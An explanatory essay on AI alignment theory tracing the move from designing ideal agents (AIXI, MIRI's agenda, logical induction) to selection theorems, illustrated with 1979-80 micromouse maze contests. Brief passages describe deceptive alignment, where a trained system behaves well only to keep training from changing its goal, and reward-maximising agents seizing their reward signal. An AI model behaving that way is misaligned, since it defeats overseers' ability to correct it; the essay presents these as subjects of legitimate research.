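# From designing ideal agents to asking what selection produces

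## What is the difference between designing an agent and asking what selection produces?

In artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory, an agent is broadly any system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a thermostat, a trading firm or a person. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have asked two different questions about agents. The earlier theoretical work was mostly about how an ideal agent should reason and decide. More recent work starts with a selection process, meaning any process that uses a score to keep or strengthen some candidates over others, and examines which agents survive it and what they are like inside. Natural selection is one such process. Another is gradient training, which is used to build modern AI and repeatedly adjusts a neural network's internal numbers towards a better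 score. *Understanding Selection Theorems* also includes a researcher choosing among designs and a market in which bad traders go bankrupt.

### A maze and two ways through it

The two questions can have different answers even for a simple task. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, gives the example of a robot in a maze without loops, scored on whether it ever reaches the end. The rule "stay against the left wall" always succeeds. Corridors without loops branch like a tree, so a robot following the wall goes down each branch to its dead end and back until it reaches the exit. It doesn't need a map or compare routes.

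Someone asked to design a maze-solver would more likely write a planner, a program that records the junctions, compares the possible routes and steers the robot along the best one. If the only test is whether the robot gets out, the planner and the wall-follower score the same.

Engineers ran something close to this experiment in 1979. The contest in IEEE Spectrum's *The amazing micromice* (1979) called for a "thinking mouse", a self-contained robot that could solve a maze and avoid its earlier mistakes on later runs. Fifteen robots entered the final and six got through. Two of the six, Moonlight Special and Moonlight Express, were planners: they explored the maze on their first run, stored its junctions in memory, and drove the shortest route on their second and third. But the $1,000 grand prize went to a third robot from the same team, Moonlight Flash, which followed the right-hand wall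 and finished its first run in about 30 seconds. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The battle of the wall huggers* (1979), the team decided to build it at an earlier time trial, where a rival wall-follower with no electronic intelligence at all, Harvey Wallbanger, had made a fast run. (Moonlight Flash did have a microprocessor. It used it to take corners without slowing down.)

The next year, the organisers of the first European contest moved the goal to the centre of the maze and left a loop of corridor around it. *On Micromice and the First European Micromouse Competition* (Caplinger, 1980) calls this loop a moat. A robot that follows the outer wall circles the moat and returns to where it started. So selection removes wall-followers once the set of mazes includes ones with loops, and one might expect planners to replace them.

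They did not, at least not that year. Nine robots came to the London finals, and only Stirling Mouse reached the centre, once, after some human handling. Caplinger describes it as both the most primitive entry and the most successful. It used a centre-seeking rule and sometimes spiralled outward or retraced its own path. A single success is thin evidence, but it illustrates the general difficulty that a harder test which removes one shortcut may leave another.

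### The basic terms

The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, here the maze and the robot's place in it. Its *state* is a full description of it at one moment, which in this case means the cell the robot occupies and the direction it faces. An *observation* is what the sensors detect, perhaps only whether there is a wall to the left, ahead and to the right. It usually contains much less information than the state, since many junctions look alike. An *action* is a move such as "forward" or "turn left", and a *history* is the sequence of all observations and actions so far.

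A *policy* is the rule that maps a history to the next action, however the rule is computed. The left-wall policy is to turn left if there is an opening, otherwise go straight, otherwise turn right, otherwise turn round. It uses only the latest observation in the history. Some policies also take in a *goal*, which in its simplest form is a set of states to reach, and act differently for different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies these goal-conditioned policies. The left-wall policy is not goal-conditioned, because it makes the same turns whichever corner of the maze its owner wants it to visit.

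Actions do not always have the intended effect. The *transition probability*, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, is the chance that the environment moves to state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. On a slippery floor, "forward" might move the robot one cell with probability 0.9 and leave it in place with probability 0.1. The builders of Fred, another London entrant, measured how far their robot skidded when it braked and programmed a correction. The official floor had different friction, and Caplinger reports that they could not adjust the correction in time.

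A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\, U(o)$$

where $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$. Expected utility theory, in the summary given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, comes down to choosing the act for which this number is highest.

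Suppose a fast exit has utility 10, a slow exit 6 and getting stuck 0. The robot can take a shortcut across a slippery patch, which gives a fast exit with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it stuck. The shortcut's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The long way round always gives a slow exit, with utility 6, so the shortcut is better. If the probability of getting across falls to 0.5, the shortcut's expected utility falls to 5 and the long way is better. Because the right choice depends on these transition probabilities, much of the later theory is about whether a successful agent must in some sense possess them.

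*Regret* measures how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable in the same task. A robot that always takes the long way has a regret of 1 when the patch is safe enough to be worth crossing and 0 when it is not. Regret depends on how performance is scored. In the 1979 maze, the shortest route was 8 metres long, the right-wall route 15.83 metres and the left-wall route 30.05 metres. Both wall-following routes have zero regret if the score counts only getting out, but regrets of 7.83 and 22.05 metres if it counts distance.

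Richens and colleagues use a failure rate $\delta$, which is closely related to regret. The agent must achieve each goal with at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible probability. If the best policy reaches the exit 90% of the time and a robot reaches it 81% of the time, the robot meets the condition with $\delta = 0.1$.

The last term is the *look-up table*, a policy stored as a list that pairs every possible history with an action and has no other structure. Altair points out that any well-performing policy could have a table version, which makes it hard to infer a policy's internal structure from its performance. Such tables would be enormous, however. A sensor that reports wall or no wall in three directions has eight possible readings, so there are $8^{10}$, or over a billion, sequences of ten readings alone. Altair therefore suggests limiting the length of a policy's description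 as one way to exclude tables. Another way is to widen the range of tasks. A table of fixed size needs a default action for histories it does not list, and *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves that, as the environments grow without limit, such a table's performance grows no faster than that of the default action alone. For example, a robot that goes forward at every unfamiliar junction will do poorly in large mazes.

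### Behaviour, information and structure

Suppose a robot uses a planner to navigate a small maze. Someone runs the planner on every history and every goal that could come up, records its choices in a table and installs the table in a second robot. The two robots now have identical *behaviour*, meaning that they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They differ in *structure*, the way each one computes its policy, because the first searches over routes on a stored map and the second looks up a row in the table. *Behavior versus structure*, a page from the research group Dovetail, illustrates the distinction with quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps.

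A policy can also carry *information*, meaning what an observer can work out from it. People easily confuse this with structure. Suppose an observer watches the robot at the slippery patch, and knows the three utilities and that the robot chooses well. If the robot takes the shortcut, its chance of getting across must be at least 0.6, because below that the long way would be better. This inference relies only on the robot's choices, so it also works on the robot with the table. No row in that table states the chance of slipping, and no part of the robot calculates with it, yet the policy carries as much information about the floor as the planner's does. The wall-follower's policy carries no information about any particular maze, because its rule is the same in all of them.

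A good deal of confusion about "world models" comes from this difference. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error, and they prove that a policy which does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals determines such an estimate. Their result is about the information in the policy, and they say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

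In Altair's working picture of an agent, by contrast, the world model is one of three parts, alongside a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. Altair uses "agent" only for things built this way and "policy" for anything that may or may not be an agent. A table copied from a good enough planner, and large enough to cover the goals in question, would have a world model in the information sense but not in the structural sense. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a robot that uses such a table and still disagree about whether it "contains a world model".

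*Behavior versus structure* argues that structure matters even when two systems seem to behave the same way, because nobody observes all of a system's behaviour, and structure determines what it will do on untried inputs. For example, the planner and the wall-follower both get out of every loop-free maze, but they behave differently in a maze with a moat.

Inferring structure from behaviour is hard, however. A reader of the post *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* objected that it cannot be done without assumptions about what is inside. The reader described a box with a wire and a red button that makes current flow when pressed. The box might hold a simple switch, or it might send a radio signal to a nearby circuit that does some computation and signals back to close the switch. The author replied that one can measure more, such as the delay before the current starts,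 or a program's size and running time. That seems right, but a program's size is a fact about the mechanism, so the author partly concedes the objection. The agent structure problem is whether a modest set of such extra facts is enough to infer agent-like structure from agent-like behaviour.

### Normative, descriptive and engineering claims

A *normative* claim is about how an agent ought to decide. A *descriptive* claim, in this subject, is about what selected systems are like. An *engineering* claim is about what to build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory has been used both to explain how people should choose and, in classical economics, to describe how they do choose. It adds that the theory's failures as a description do not settle whether people should follow it.

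The maze-solvers show the same independence. Even if a robot ought to take the route with the highest expected utility, a wall-follower could still win the prize, and neither point settles what a team with a few months and a small budget should build. Art Boland, a designer of the Moonlight robots, told IEEE Spectrum that the real obstacle to intelligent mice was physical control, since a robot that cannot drive accurately and repeatably cannot learn a maze. The designers of two Canadian entries, Dudley and Mushka, planned to use a microprocessor and a learning program. They ran out of time and fitted simple logic circuits instead, and both robots solved the maze.

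A single theorem can support claims of all these kinds, depending on what one adds to it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is, as mathematics, only an if-then statement. If an agent's preferences meet four conditions, including that it can compare any two options and that its preferences are never circular, then it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

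The normative, descriptive and engineering readings need different premises, so a reader can accept any one and reject the others. The normative reading needs the premise that a rational agent must meet the conditions. Philosophers dispute this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many deny that rationality requires being able to compare everything. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a descriptive reading, in which an agent with circular preferences will pay to trade its way round the circle and end up poorer, so competition may favour agents that look like maximisers "even if they were not designed that way". This argument needs someone to offer the trades and the losses to be large enough to matter. On the engineering reading, one should write down a utility function and have the machine maximise it. That requires someone to be able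 to write down the right function and the machine to have enough computing power to maximise it. Levine counts the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture.

Selection theorems describe what kind of agent a filter will favour across a broad class of environments. As Altair writes, "we're not trying to understand how to build the perfect agent". But people mostly work on these theorems with building in mind. *Understanding Selection Theorems* expresses the hope that knowing which agents arise in which environments will make it easier to know what aligned systems look like and how to make them. Richens and colleagues go further and take their theorem as a reason to give AI systems explicit world models, since a general agent will have to learn one anyway. The theorem doesn't establish this advice, though it may well be sound. The proof shows that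 a capable policy carries certain information, but whether a separate, purpose-built model is the best way to supply that information depends on cost, reliability and safety.

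## Why did researchers stop trying to specify the ideal agent?

Much early alignment theory tried to specify mathematically how a perfectly rational agent would learn and decide, so that engineers would have something definite to approximate. Between 2014 and 2021, researchers grew more worried about systems produced by training, which nobody designs in detail, and some also came to doubt that ideal agency has a tidy theory. No single result ended the earlier work, and other researchers continued it.

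### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published the best-known specification, later named AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in April 2000. In the abstract, he argued that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" but said its major drawback was that no computer can run it.

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward. It treats the environment as an unknown computer program $q$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, which is easier to follow in two steps. The first step gives a weight to every complete history $h$, meaning the agent's past so far plus one possible future:

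$$w(h) = \sum_{q \text{ reproduces } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The sum covers every program $q$ that would produce this history when a universal computer runs it on the agent's actions. Each program has a length in bits, $\ell(q)$, and shorter programs count for more because they are simpler explanations.

The second step chooses the action. Write $e_i$ for the observation and reward that arrive in cycle $i$, and $R(h)$ for the total reward from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$, the end of the agent's life. AIXI takes the action $a_k$ that maximises

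$$\sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} R(h)\, w(h).$$

The alternating sums and maxima look ahead, averaging over what might come back and picking the best action at each later step.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of four to one. One cycle remains. Under the shorter program, "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0, and under the longer one, "left" gives 0 and "right" gives 3. The weighted average reward is 0.8 for "left" and 0.6 for "right", so AIXI goes left. If more cycles remained, a reward of 0 after going left would rule out the shorter program.

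Hutter describes AIXI as a definition more than an algorithm, because it is only limit-computable. A computer could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had settled. Programmers can still approximate AIXI, and one approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

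### The 2014 agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wanted an ideal of this kind that would also help with safety. It announced its research agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda first appeared as Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), and a revised version is titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

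Soares and Fallenstein defend doing theory first with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the ends of games. The full tree is far too large to build, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would be quite hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program without the idea of the tree. They wanted a similar idealised solution for general intelligence before anyone built a smarter-than-human machine, because testing can't cover every situation such a machine would meet.

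AIXI captured part of what researchers wanted in an ideal agent, but it is modeled as separate from the world it acts on and maximizes only a reward signal. Soares and Fallenstein expected agents of this type to seize control of that signal. Much of their agenda concerns what a better ideal would need.

The decision theory problem is to say what would happen if an agent acted differently. For example, two copies of the same program might play a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Standard causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed and recommends defecting, but the copy is certain to make the same move. The agent needs a way to reason about what would happen if its code produced an output that it will not in fact produce.

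Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Someone might know exactly how a complicated machine works and still be unable to say where a ball dropped into it will come out. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes a reasoner who immediately knows every consequence of their knowledge.

The agenda also covers agents that build smarter successors. An agent can't vet a successor by predicting its every move, because a successor it could predict that fully would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. It can't safely base that trust on the natural argument, "my reasoning is sound, and my successor reasons as I do", because a formal system that reasons this way about itself becomes inconsistent.

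### How the method worked: logical induction

Researchers often listed the criteria a good reasoner should satisfy, then looked for a construction that satisfied them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) did this for logical uncertainty, starting from a problem for probability theory. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies this fact about π, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

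"Logical Induction" collects 17 desiderata from the literature. The first is that a computer can carry out the reasoner's method. The fourth is that a reasoner with no quick way to find the digits of π gives a probability of about 10% to "the *n*th digit is a 7". The eleventh is that the reasoner expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. The twelfth is that nobody can in practice run a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets that loses it money whatever happens.

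"Logical Induction" treats beliefs as market prices. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The criterion, roughly, is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits. Suppose the market priced every claim of the form "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, and one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sold one share for each digit would collect 30 cents per share and pay out 10 cents on average, so their profits would grow without limit. A market that meets the criterion can't keep mispricing the digits this way. It also can't keep pricing pairs of mutually exclusive claims at 60 cents each, because a trader could sell both shares in each pair for $1.20 and owe at most $1. The algorithm finds suitable prices by merging the possible traders into one "supertrader",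 adding more each day, and setting prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

Garrabrant and colleagues built the algorithm to meet only the first and twelfth desiderata, and proved that the second to eleventh follow. This is probably the best evidence that the method could work. The thirteenth desideratum is that belief in a general law should approach certainty as the reasoner sees all the law's instances. No method can combine this with the first two, so no reasoner can meet the full list. The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to think about, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to hold. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

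### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* mainly criticizes AIXI for being separate from its environment. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, from March 2018, had already sorted most of the same problems into categories. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* lists *Embedded Agency*, and a paper version followed in February 2019.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is too small to hold an accurate model of it, and she can reason about herself as she would about any other object in it.

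A simple decision procedure can fail just because the program running it can reason about itself. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, and its only goal is to get more money. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". If a proof of this existed, the program would find it and take the $5. "I take 10" would then be false, and since in logic a false premise implies anything, the statement would be true. So the program can prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

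Demski and Garrabrant describe their problems as largely a "refactoring" of the 2014 agenda. But they give new prominence to subsystem alignment, which introduced the question of what selection produces into a programme about design. People often solve a hard problem by searching through many candidates that they do not understand and keeping one that works. If the search is rich enough, the candidate they keep may itself be optimising for a goal, possibly a different one from theirs.

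### Programs that nobody writes

Deep learning made it normal to build agents without specifying how they make decisions. An engineer picks an objective and a learning algorithm, and gradient training sets the model's parameters, so there is no line of code where the engineer could install the correct decision theory. MIRI began to respond to this early. "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (Taylor et al., 2016) set out eight research areas.

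In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues focused on the risks from the algorithm that a trained system itself runs. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "below".

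They ask when training would favour such a thing. Suppose a task comes in $N$ variants, each of which needs a different policy, and training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. A program that can do $x$ bits of searching while it runs costs $f(x)$ bits to find. Training spends the rest on tuning, spread over the $N$ variants. The best value of $x$ maximises

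$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If $P = 100$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$, then with 2 variants the best $x$ is 1, and tuning supplies 49.5 bits per variant. With 10 variants the best $x$ is 5, and tuning supplies only 7.5 bits per variant. With 20 variants, training uses all 100 bits to find a program that searches, leaving none for tuning. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and nobody knows $f$ for a real network. Still, it is an argument about selection that starts from the variety of the tasks and reaches a conclusion about what is inside the selected program.

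A learning process that favours short programs might arrive at one that can solve any maze, even after training on only one maze. This is because a general route-finder takes far fewer bits to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze.

The mesa-optimiser's objective need not match the one the engineer chose. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a point for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. Training can't distinguish an agent that heads for doors from one that heads for red things, but the two go to different places in a maze with blue doors and red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the mesa-optimiser's objective to the engineer's the *inner alignment problem*. They worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a capable system with a different objective behaves well during training only so that training won't change that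 objective.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* was theoretical. It stated that systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that "optimiser" had no general and precise definition.

### Doubts about a clean theory

Other objections applied to the ideal itself, no matter who or what builds the agent. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced capability, and thought even a primitive prototype would help more.

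In September 2018 the researcher Richard Ngo published a post titled "Realism about rationality". Ngo used the phrase for a set of attitudes, including the beliefs that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general and that an ideal decision theory exists. He suspected that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Momentum has a short, exact formula. Fitness is also a real and useful concept, but what makes an animal fit depends on many details of its body and surroundings.

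This was only a doubt, and logical induction counts somewhat against it, since so much followed from its one criterion. Biologists have a good theory of natural selection without any formula for the ideal organism, so researchers might likewise study what selection produces without first specifying the ideal agent.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, came to the study of agency from biology and finance. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the alignment podcast AXRP, he describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists talk about the cell's information and goals but model it as a system of chemical reactions, and Wentworth knew of no method for deriving the goals from the reactions. Markets also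 puzzled him, because even an ideal market that nobody can exploit need not maximise any utility function. He wanted a theory that would fit bacteria, markets, people and neural networks. *Selection Theorems*, which he published in late September 2021, turned this aim into a research programme.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that very powerful AI might resemble the ideal agent more than it resembles a bacterium. Wentworth regards the ideal as a limiting case that real agents approach, and he studies real agents to learn what the ideal looks like. When an actual market doesn't match the mathematics of ideal agents, he takes that as a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong.

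### MIRI's own account

MIRI's explanation of its change of strategy, published on 22 November 2018, does not fit a simple move from design to selection. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) says that embedded agency remained a major focus, alongside newer work in which MIRI built software to test its ideas. One theme of the newer work was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent. This is a design project, arguably more ambitious than the 2014 agenda.

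Soares gives practical reasons for the change. The new work could use good engineers, while the old work needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI had more money, and the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many of its staff. He also says the purpose of the theory was "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense, and that it was never meant as a blueprint. On this view, logical induction succeeded even though nobody would run it, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of the subject.

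Soares shared the fear behind *Risks from Learned Optimization*. He writes that evolution selected for spreading genes but produced humans who pursue ice cream and use birth control. Hubinger and colleagues responded to this fear by studying what training might produce, whereas Soares and others at MIRI looked for an alternative to training.

MIRI announced in the same update that it would keep most new results private, so its progress is hard to judge. In December 2020 it reported that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about these directions. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky came to feel that their past alignment research had failed, and saw no new direction promising enough to commit to. Readers of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* discussed a turn towards policy and public outreach. MIRI's attempt to design an alternative therefore faded mainly for lack of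 progress.

### How clean was the break?

The shift from designing ideal agents to asking what selection produces wasn't very clean. Scott Garrabrant co-wrote *Logical Induction*, *Embedded Agency* and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and also posed the agent structure problem in 2019. MIRI supported the research behind *Risks from Learned Optimization* and, before the paper came out, mentioned it under the working title "The Inner Alignment Problem" when describing its Agent Foundations work.

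The 2014 agenda also included the worry about selection. Soares and Fallenstein open their technical discussion with a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs. Its task was to make an oscillator, but it turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They also cite Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" for the claim that nearly all goals are easier to meet with more resources. In that paper, Omohundro used coherence arguments to predict that self-improving systems would come to act like utility maximisers, whatever their builders intended.

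Not everyone stopped working on the design question. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which had a status report as late as April 2023, still aims for a mathematical theory of agents that could help researchers design aligned ones.

The mathematics carried over as well. Wentworth counts the coherence theorems among existing selection theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues had shown that a market can serve as a logical inductor, a result useful to designers. Wentworth extended this to show that any logical inductor behaves like a market, however it came about. The equivalence covers only behaviour, so it does not settle whether a logical inductor contains anything like a market.

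## What is a selection theorem, and what would one have to show?

Wentworth's 2021 post *Selection Theorems* defines a selection theorem as a result about which type signatures of agents will be selected for in some broad class of environments. One of the post's examples of raw material for such a theorem is the biological observation that organisms fixed in one place don't usually develop brains. *Selection Theorems* raises the question of whether someone could generalize this into a theorem about agents.

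### Type signatures

The term "type signature" comes from programming, where it specifies the kinds of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. An agent's type signature covers three things. *Representation* is what the agent's high-level parts are and what kind of data structure each one is. *Interfaces* are the inputs and outputs that connect the parts to each other and to the environment. *Embedding* is how this abstract description relates to the physical system.

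For a household thermostat, the representation is two numbers, the target temperature and the measured temperature. The interfaces are the incoming temperature and the on-or-off signal sent to the heater. The embedding identifies the numbers with physical parts. In an old mechanical model, the target is the position of the dial and the measured temperature is the bend of a metal strip.

For agents in general, Wentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) starts from a signature proposed by Garrabrant, $(A \to B) \to A$. Here $A$ stands for actions and $B$ for outcomes, so $A \to B$ is a model that maps each action to an outcome. The agent takes this model as input and returns an action. A maze planner fits this signature. Given a model in which left leads to a dead end and right to the exit, it returns "right", and if the two are swapped, it returns "left". The wall-follower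 doesn't fit, because it takes in a sensor reading rather than a model of outcomes.

Goals also have type signatures, which Wentworth thinks economists and AI researchers neglect. The inputs to a utility function might be the outcomes of bets, complete states of the world or whole histories. The inputs to human goals seem to be things in a person's own picture of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, and nobody could settle a bet on those directly.

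### What the expected-utility theorems assume and derive

A selection theorem typically assumes some parts of the signature, often without stating them, and derives others. Wentworth's main example is the coherence theorems, which show that agents whose choices avoid certain losses act as if they maximise expected utility.

Suppose an agent will buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. To be safe from Dutch books, its prices for all such tickets must obey the rules of probability. An observer can therefore treat the 30-cent price as the agent's 30% probability of rain, just as share prices are treated as probabilities in logical induction. In fuller versions of the argument, the observer can also recover a utility function.

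The theorem derives a representation made up of probabilities and utilities. It assumes most of the interfaces, since it starts with a list of bets and their outcomes, and the probabilities and utilities apply only to those outcomes. It also assumes a very weak embedding. The agent affects the world only through the bets, and it "has" a probability of 0.3 only in the sense that it trades as if it did, whether or not the number is stored anywhere inside it.

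These theorems differ in how much they assume. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with lotteries whose probabilities are already given, and derive only the utilities. Wentworth sees this as a problem because one then needs a reason from outside the theorem to describe the agent's situation with those probabilities.

Coherence theorems usually assume that the agent has no internal state that affects its preferences, and dropping this assumption changes the conclusion. The agent's goal then consists of several utility functions instead of one, and the agent avoids only options that are worse under at least one of them and better under none. Wentworth had proved this result only for choices without uncertainty.

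### From a theorem to a prediction

Predicting what evolution or training will produce takes more than a theorem about good agents. One has to specify the filter, meaning the score that decides which systems survive, and the class of environments in which they earn it. One then has to prove that systems lacking some property score worse, and give a reason to think that the process will find the better scorers.

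*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) provides most of this for memory. For example, a robot might face two junctions that look identical to its sensors, with one guess at each. The exit is on the left with probability 0.75 at the first junction and on the right with probability 0.75 at the second. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the routes by which it arrived, it must guess "left" equally often at both. If it always guesses "left", it succeeds 75% of the time at the first junction and 25% at the second, where the best possible rate is also 75%. Nayebi measures regret as the share of the best achievable success that an agent gives up, which here is zero at the first junction and two-thirds at the second, or one-third on average. Any mixture of guesses gives the same average, so a robot with an average regret below one-third must remember something that separates the two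 junctions.

The filter here is average regret, and the class of environments must include such pairs of junctions. If nobody tests the robot at one junction in a pair, the argument gives no reason for it to tell the two apart. Nayebi makes the general point that different tests select for different internal structure. The proof assumes a robot that already has low regret and does not show whether any training method would produce one.

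Wentworth's original definition allows a selection theorem to describe optimal agents without mentioning selection. Coherence theorems, for example, show only that any strategy of the wrong form is worse than some other strategy. Wentworth adds the expectation that selection will favour the better one, all else being equal. This definition is rather broad, since a theorem about optimal agents can serve the older project of designing ideal agents equally well. It becomes a selection theorem through an informal argument that some process gets close to the optimum.

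That argument can fail because evolution changes organisms in small steps, so it can't reach an excellent design if all similar designs are useless. Wentworth therefore expected the key results to concern optima that are *broad*, meaning that small changes to the system barely reduce performance, and *robust*, meaning that small changes to the environment barely reduce it. He thought systems at such optima would tend to be modular, built from parts that interact only weakly.

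One of Wentworth's arguments for this doesn't work as stated. For two parameters, he measures the width of a peak by the determinant $f_{11}f_{22} - f_{12}^2$, where $f_{11}$ and $f_{22}$ are the curvatures along each parameter and $f_{12}$ is their interaction. He concludes that peaks are broadest when the interaction is small, but a larger determinant means a narrower peak. If both curvatures have size 1, raising the interaction from 0 to 0.8 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.36 and makes the region of near-optimal settings about two-thirds larger. Simulations in which goals that varied in a modular way led to modular systems are better support, although he knew of no general theorem that explained them.

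Other work models the selection process itself. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider lineages of copied agents that must choose between doing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. All copies in a generation face the same conditions, and only those that took the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose each of these leaves two descendants, and eight out of ten generations reward the task. Over those ten generations, a lineage in which 80% of copies do the task grows almost sevenfold, while an evenly split lineage ends at its original size. A lineage in which every copy does the task dies out the first time obeying the rule is rewarded, even though its members have the best individual chance of reward in any given generation (80%, against 68% in the lineage that grows).

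Selection here is by growth rate, so it follows directly that the fastest-growing lineage will take over from the others present. But the result depends on special assumptions, including shared conditions and all-or-nothing reproduction, and a lineage with roughly the right mixture still has to arise.

### Behaviour or structure?

Wentworth was most interested in internal structure, for example whether evolved agents have separate modules for their world model, their goals and their search. He expected that they would, at least for large agents in complex environments.

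In October 2021, the researcher Adam Shimi announced an analysis of the programme in the comments on *Selection Theorems*. He argued that the existing theorems establish only *behavioural constraints*, which require the agent to act like a member of some class or to be able to do some task. The programme's goal is to establish *structural constraints*, which concern how the agent does this.

Shimi traced this gap to the kind of selection the theorems use. Most rely on a *criterion*, an abstract condition such as "nobody can make a sure profit from this agent". Researchers tend to find these theorems by working backwards from a behaviour to a condition that guarantees it. The result can be nontrivial, but it only shows what would select for the behaviour, and someone still has to argue that a real process enforces the condition. A *mechanism* is such a process, such as natural selection or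 gradient training. Shimi expected proofs about structure to need mechanisms, and to hold only with high probability, because a process can always come across some ad hoc system, like the wall-following micromice, that scores well without the structure.

A structural theorem might show that most high scorers have the structure, or that the selection process finds high scorers with the structure more easily than those without it. A critic could reply by showing that the same process readily finds high scorers that lack the structure.

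Assuming a broad class of environments makes a theorem easier to prove, because each flaw will be penalised in some situation. But Shimi also pointed out that it makes the theorem harder to apply, since the real environment must contain those situations too.

### Does the theorem have to be about agents?

In a review of *Selection Theorems*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod called the programme the most promising of its type but objected to the word "agent". A base language model, trained only to predict text, is powerful but does not fit the traditional picture of an agent pursuing goals. If the first generally intelligent systems came mainly from such training, theorems about agents might not apply to them. DragonGod instead proposed theorems about *artifacts*, meaning any products of optimisation, such as the human brain, trained networks, the quicksort algorithm and 1.41421356237, an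 approximation to the square root of 2 produced by Newton's method.

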